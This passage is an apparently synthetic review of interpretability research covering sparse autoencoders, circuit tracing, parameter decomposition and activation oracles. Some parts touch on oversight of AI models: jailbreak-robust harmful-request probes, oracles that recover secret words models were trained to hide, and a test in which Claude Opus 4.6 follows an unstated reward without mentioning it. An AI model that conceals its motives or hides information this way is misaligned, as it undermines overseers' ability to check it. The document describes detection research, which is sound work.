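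One remedy is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which arranges features in nested groups that must each reconstruct the activations alone. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 16,384 features in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Its first group has 512 features, the next has those plus 1,024 more, and so on. The smallest group has little room for specific features, so it needs general ones that work without exceptions. In SAEBench, which compared seven designs and more than 200 trained autoencoders, Matryoshka versions did best on five of the eight tests, including the one for absorption, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. However, in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with rare and common features, the Matryoshka version was one of the three autoencoders that recovered less than a tenth of the features.

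Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that much splitting comes from allowing too few features to be active. In their experiments, the general "a" feature got worse as the dictionary grew but improved again at the largest sizes, where they also allowed more active features. The dip disappeared when they allowed the small dictionaries the same number of active features. For letters, cities and biological species, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features were on average best at recovering both general and specific categories.

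They also looked for hierarchies without specifying one in advance, by finding pairs of features in which activity in one implied activity in the other. The largest dictionary for the Google model contained 114,762 such pairs, which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. This is better evidence for taxonomies than a search that starts from a human list would give, though it comes from models that summarise texts, not from the middle layers of a chatbot. It also doesn't show that the network computes "jazz" from "music".

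### Does a second training run find the same features?

If a dictionary lists the concepts a network really uses, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for a smaller dictionary and model, and even with nine runs to compare, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

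Autoencoders with the original penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even though TopK did much better on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the feature's activity well. The closest match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some readable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

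More recent work makes the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average of about 75%. Removing unstable features did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

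The unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space. This can happen even when no individual features match. For example, the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the same space as (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 gives no matches. Two runs may therefore identify the same part of the space as important but divide it into different features. The shared region can help a researcher find where information is, but it doesn't help with naming a single feature.

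Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that there is a correct division and that dictionaries approach it as they grow. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. With p_i for the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and features ranked from most to least common, the proof guarantees recovery if

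p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where m is the size of the dictionary, M is the number of atomic features and C is a constant. A feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. This explains why a small dictionary and a large one should share their common features.

The theory passed its main test. About 73% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary for the Google model, and 69% for a second model, had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. But the 73% is only about 3,000 features, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of the rest are rarer, and the theory's guarantees don't cover those. The criterion for a match was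 also looser than Paulo and Belrose's, since it didn't require the encoder directions to match. The two results are compatible if only common features are stable. The rare ones may be the most important to someone looking for a dangerous but unusual behaviour.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a reference dictionary they trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Many of the standard scores barely changed or fluctuated without a trend, so researchers can't use them to judge whether the individual features have stabilized.

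### Readable features from random numbers

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds learned concepts should find far less in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the autoencoders' features, and the researchers scored how well each description picked out the tokens that activated its feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

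The likely reason is that text itself is full of structure. Each word has its own vector, and a random network preserves much of the difference between words. A feature for the word "dog" can therefore have an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. When Heap and colleagues replaced the word vectors with new random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

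In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders pick up something networks learn in training, and that the usual score for labels doesn't measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment. They used a trained network, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in another the encoder's. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The study's summary compares these baselines with full training:

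| Test | Full training | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it looks. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still gain a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction during training, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were frozen at their random starting points, the variance captured fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training in the same settings. But the frozen directions detected concepts as well as the trained ones in at least one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will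 match a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

### Comparisons with probes and prompts

In 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks and mostly found that the autoencoders' dictionaries didn't help. A dictionary that contained the concepts a model uses ought to have helped with these tasks.

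In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. They tested conditions in which the features might help, with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, but the classifiers trained on features did worse on average in every setting. Combining the features with other methods did not consistently improve results either. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that early results often favoured sparse autoencoders until they looked harder for a strong baseline.

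*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers both detection and steering. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers generated texts with and without the concept and tested how well each method could tell them apart. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary linear probe and a prompt to a language model, beat the sparse autoencoder. For steering, the researchers strengthened the autoencoder feature that best predicted the concept, then used a language model to check whether the answers were fluent, relevant and about the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on suitable examples) both worked better than strengthening the feature.

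At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task on which they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot and tested them on new datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A probe that reads only a few meaningful features should, they thought, be less likely to latch on to accidental patterns. The results were:

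| Probe | Training data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 features | Fits well | Distinctly worse |
| One feature | Does not fit | Much worse |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The group suggested several explanations, including that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many smaller ones. These findings and other groups' results led them to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept the method for exploring unexplained behaviour.

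Later work has weakened the result on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, by improving how they chose and labelled the features. The dictionary evidently contained good directions for steering that the original test had missed. But they used supervision to select the features, so their result doesn't show that the same directions can be found without naming a concept first.

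### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders more broadly. They point out that in all these comparisons, the researcher supplies the concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. A probe or a prompt can do that directly, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can never contain more information than the activations it came from. They argue that sparse autoencoders should be better at listing candidate concepts when nobody knows which ones matter.

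Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues that asked what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, looking for telling phrases, or using the same vectors without the autoencoder. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Errors in the autoencoder's features do less harm here because people can test a written hypothesis by labeling the headlines themselves, without using the feature.

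Other groups have used the same approach to compare models and audit training data. One found that the larger of two versions of the OLMo 2 model was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another examined human ratings of chatbot answers, which companies use to train models, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to give lower ratings to answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Despite their negative result, Smith and colleagues also used features to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have used these differences to tell the prompts apart.

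The distinction explains much of the conflicting evidence, but not all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on two discovery tasks, finding accidental patterns and finding faulty data, and got similar results with simple methods. Smith and colleagues think they could have found their formatting problem without features, given more time. So in some cases, sparse autoencoders may mainly make discovery more convenient.

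Discovering something about a collection of text is also different from discovering something about a network. Movva and colleagues' hypotheses concern headlines, and they would be just as useful if the network that produced the vectors had never represented the concepts in them separately. Heap and colleagues found readable features in random networks, which shows that text alone can give rise to such features. As with a probe, only an intervention can show that the network uses a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before a language model began the line of verse that would end in that word, and they confirmed the feature's role by intervening on it.

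## How well can the steps from concept to concept be traced?

A feature dictionary can show that a language model represents Dallas, Austin and Texas, but not whether the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that features describe activations in isolation, whereas much of a model's behaviour comes from parts that work together across layers. Researchers usually describe these interactions as a circuit, but in the 1990s, for example, some described networks that read one symbol at a time as simple machines that switch between a few states.

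### Ablation, patching and two scores

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. The nodes are parts of the network, such as attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or features, and the edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another. Researchers find out which parts belong to a circuit by altering them and seeing what changes.

Ablation removes a part of the network or fixes it at its average activation. Like deleting words or pixels, this can put the network in a state that never arose in training. Activation patching avoids this by using activations from a second prompt. For example, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John". The researcher records a part's activation on the second prompt and inserts it into the run on the first. If the model now prefers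 "John", that part carried information about who was giving the apple.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, note that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a random new name, the experiment tests how the model prefers Mary to a stranger, not how it prefers Mary to John. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

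Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means the network with every part ablated. A common way to measure completeness is to apply the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (m(network without the circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

A complete circuit has a completeness score close to 0, because the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without it. Suppose m is 5 for the whole network and 1 for an empty circuit. If a circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. If the network without it gives 1.4, its completeness score is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1, and the circuit passes both tests. If the network without it gives 4.2, its completeness score is 0.8, which means the circuit can produce the behaviour but so can the parts it leaves out.

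Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may omit parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. The first is higher when circuits perform the task well. The second measures how far a circuit's performance is from the whole network's, whether better or worse, so it is the right measure for learning what the network does.

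### Benchmarks of circuit finding

Mueller and colleagues compared interpretability methods on models identifying indirect objects (the Mary and John task), doing arithmetic and answering two sets of multiple-choice questions. Attribution methods, including versions of Integrated Gradients applied to internal parts, were best at finding circuits, along with methods that learn which parts they can switch off. They also tested how well methods could find where a model stores a particular intermediate variable. A method trained with examples of that variable did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

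These results rank the methods but don't show that the best circuit is a good explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether the same parts recur across examples of one task, and whether circuits for different tasks differ. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent across examples, but largely the same MLP layers appeared in the circuits for every task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. For arithmetic, a circuit of heads and layers may therefore consist mostly of parts the model uses for every task, while a circuit of neurons may apply to only one sum.

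*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the MIB benchmark to neurons and autoencoder features, the level at which Arora and colleagues found compact circuits for subject–verb agreement.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing a model's steps on one prompt at a time. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, and the largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million. With the transcoder substituted in, the research model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the cases tested.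 The test excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict and tokens it predicted incorrectly.

The substitute isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

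With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error term that contributes −0.2. Its total input is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 3, and two-thirds of that comes from the "Texas" feature.

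The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and discards the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In a graph for completing an acronym, for example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial "d" mattered. Anthropic has since released software that lets others build such graphs.

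### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for this prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

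A graph describes the corrected substitute, so the researchers had to test the graph against the original model. If "Texas" is a real intermediate step, replacing its features with those for "California" should produce California's capital, and the model did answer "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppressing "Texas" and seeing "Austin" become less likely, because almost any damage could do that, while few kinds of damage would make the model name another state's capital.

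The results of other interventions matched the graphs less closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the claim that the paths are separate, but not every detail of how they work.

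Across many pairs of features, the influence that the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same changes to the corrected substitute and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The tests of individual graphs are fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, often reversing their activations instead of setting them to zero, and reported the range of layers where this had the largest effect.

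### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, this figure isn't an estimate of how often the method would work on ordinary conversations. Ameisen and colleagues add that even their successful examples describe only part of the computation.

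The largest gap in the graphs is attention. They show what information moves between tokens, but not why it moves. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model chose "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt", which is the interesting step. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct date, but didn't show how the model identified the correct date.

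Error terms hide other steps, because they influence later nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest began at error terms. Unusual text makes this worse. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what caused the model to refuse.

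The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, so the researcher has to add them to the graph by hand.

Finally, the substitute can reach the same result as the original model through different steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for the city and the country repeatedly reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version compressed the repeated "Copenhagen" steps into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model uses the longer one, the graph misrepresents how that model works.

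### Several accounts of one network

Even a method that used the original network directly might not find a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues, who found 85 perfect circuits in one small XOR network, also started with two different sequences of logic gates that compute XOR and looked for neurons that carry them out. They tested each candidate by swapping activations between inputs, as in patching. Both sequences passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

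Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail a completeness test, since each had only to compute XOR by itself. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because it may have just one node fewer than a completely different circuit. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. On this view, two incompatible explanations can both be useful. However, they may predict different effects for an untested intervention, so anyone relying on one needs to know which interventions' effects it has predicted correctly. It is also unclear how far results from such small networks apply to language models, though Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

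*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem with swapping activations. Because a network may spread an intermediate step over many neurons, researchers first rearrange the activations with a reversible map, then swap part of the result and reverse the map. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. A sufficiently complex map can then itself identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate step and choose activations that produce the required output.

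Their experiments show that this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. In Pythia language models with random weights, a complex map matched an algorithm for the Mary and John task in 100% of swaps on held-out examples. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to this only after full training.

The linear restriction was therefore useful, because it distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting, but not that the map will work on new inputs. However, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and networks may store some information in ways that linear maps miss. The same trade-off arises with flexible probes, and changing the network's activations doesn't remove it. The theorem doesn't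 directly concern attribution graphs, whose edges are linear, but researchers who build these graphs also have some freedom in how they group features and choose layers.

### Taking the weights apart

Another approach avoids substitutes by dividing up the network's own weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), developed at Goodfire. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

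Wa = (v₁ · a)u₁ + (v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each piece reads the input activations a along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. If the activations have no component along v, the piece does nothing on that input.

There are endless ways to divide a table like this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes VPD's predecessor, requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that they be as simple as possible, and that each input need as few of them as possible. VPD also requires that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same activation. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter in a simple ablation, but removing either one alone changes the activation by 5. VPD therefore searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand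 them.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", they looked for the pieces responsible for "her", to which the original model gave a probability of 0.586. Without the search for damaging removals, they found a tidy graph of six pieces. One path carried the information that a princess is female, and the other used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With the search, the graph had 150 pieces:

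| What happens to the pieces outside the graph | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Partly removed to do the most damage | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does, so it looks excellent on the usual faithfulness test. But it leaves out pieces that normally stop other computations from producing different words. Braun and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same flaw, because the methods used to find them seldom test the most damaging removals. This is a serious objection to short explanations that have passed only the faithfulness test. The six pieces are still relevant, though, since removing one of them from the original model changed its top prediction to "his".

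It is also unclear how severe the test should be. An intensive search can exploit random interference between parts that the model isn't using, which would make the test reject good explanations too. VPD's pieces tolerated 20 steps of such a search moderately well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but the divergence rose to 40.2 after 320 steps. Keeping only the pieces that VPD identified as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation.

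VPD does make progress on attention. Using it, researchers found one piece that helps determine what kind of token to attend to and another that helps determine which tokens match. Together, the two pieces direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. Removing the first piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

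VPD predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method had its usual training, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objectives. VPD seems to avoid feature splitting, since making eight times as many parts available did not increase the number it used.

Editing a piece of the model tests whether it does what its label suggests. Braun and colleagues changed the output of one emoticon piece to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They had also chosen emoticons because the relevant pieces looked unusually specialised.

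Nobody has yet applied VPD to a model anywhere near the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Braun and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 pieces behind the word "her". Like Anthropic's graphs, theirs record how strongly one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the full calculation connecting them, so nobody could work out the model's answer from a graph without running the model itself.

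## Can a model's concepts be put into words automatically?

Attribution graphs and feature dictionaries are readable only once their parts have labels. People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. In some newer methods, one model describes another's activations directly, without first splitting them into features. A fluent label or description can still be inaccurate, so each method needs testing.

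### Describe, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. *Describe.* GPT-4 sees texts marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then sees only the description and some texts, and predicts the activation at each token.
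3. *Score.* The researchers compute the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how an incorrect description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Otherwise, the test doesn't check the false claim that the neuron is active on "2001".

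Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by writing sentences based on them. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% that scored at least 0.8. On average, these neurons were active on 64% of the words that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Within this group, higher scores were not associated with more accurate descriptions.

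The causal results were worse. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron had the predicted effect. This test is demanding because several neurons can share a function and compensate for one another. But the researchers also changed large sets of neurons, and on most tasks the sets with the best-scoring descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words did far better, so neurons with causal effects existed, but choosing neurons by their descriptions missed them.

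These results come from an old model and an early system for describing neurons. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues' AI agents wrote in 2026 passed stricter tests. Vagueness is a more lasting problem. More than 30% of the 2023 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

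### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add one of the studied model's activation vectors, v, at each placeholder:

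h′ = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position in an early layer. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can read vectors from different layers without a separate adjustment for each.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions that the studied model had received, such as to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest require the oracle to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, and these can be made from any text.

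The researchers then tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the prompt. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle's training had included activations only from the original model, before it acquired a secret, yet the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that didn't use the internals did better than the oracle.

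An oracle that is right 21% of the time doesn't indicate which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, which also made it more accurate. This requires the investigator to already have a list of candidates, so it doesn't help with finding something unexpected.

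### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a correct description may not come from the activations. The describing model has broad world knowledge, so it may be able to infer the prompt and then generate whatever usually goes with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports several experiments designed to tell whether descriptions come from the activations or from the describing model's own knowledge.

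Li and colleagues first used a standard test in which the describer receives activations for, say, "United States" and has to name the currency. A forerunner of activation oracles, trained on a narrower set of questions, was right 64% of the time on average with Llama 3.1 8B. The same language model was also right 64% of the time when given the text instead of the activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate. A describer could therefore pass this test by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

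A fairer test needs facts that only the studied model has. The researchers invented people, trained the studied model on their biographies and asked the describer about them. In one version, each person's background fitted the name. In another, they shuffled the backgrounds, and in the third, the names and the facts were both made up. The results for country of origin were:

| Invented people | Text only | Untrained describer | Trained describer |
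|---|---|---|---|
| Background fits the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Background shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Names and countries made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% score disappears once the name no longer gives the answer away, which suggests that the describer wasn't reading the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of this problem in the reverse experiment, where they taught the made-up facts to the describer and gave it activations from a model that had never encountered them. A describer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, but two methods gave the made-up answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question.

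Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their more broadly trained oracles, which had no knowledge of the invented people. The open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Some of these answers must have come from the activations. The highest achievable score is unclear, because activations for a bare name may not contain every fact the model can recall when asked. Even a linear probe reached only 25% on a related dataset.

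### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess that it does. A natural language autoencoder receives no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the studied model. The first reads one activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector as ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success as

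variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the final values were between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text, but the second model could still rebuild the vector from it. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would attend to in a text. This keeps the descriptions readable but gives them unknown biases. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information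 seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. A false detail can help with reconstruction, because even the wrong chronicle's title points the second model towards Korean history. In line with this, deleting false but related claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, and deleting true claims harmed it most.

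Testing claims about what the model was doing with a text takes experiments, because reading the text can only check claims about the text itself. In one experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce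 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### The J-lens

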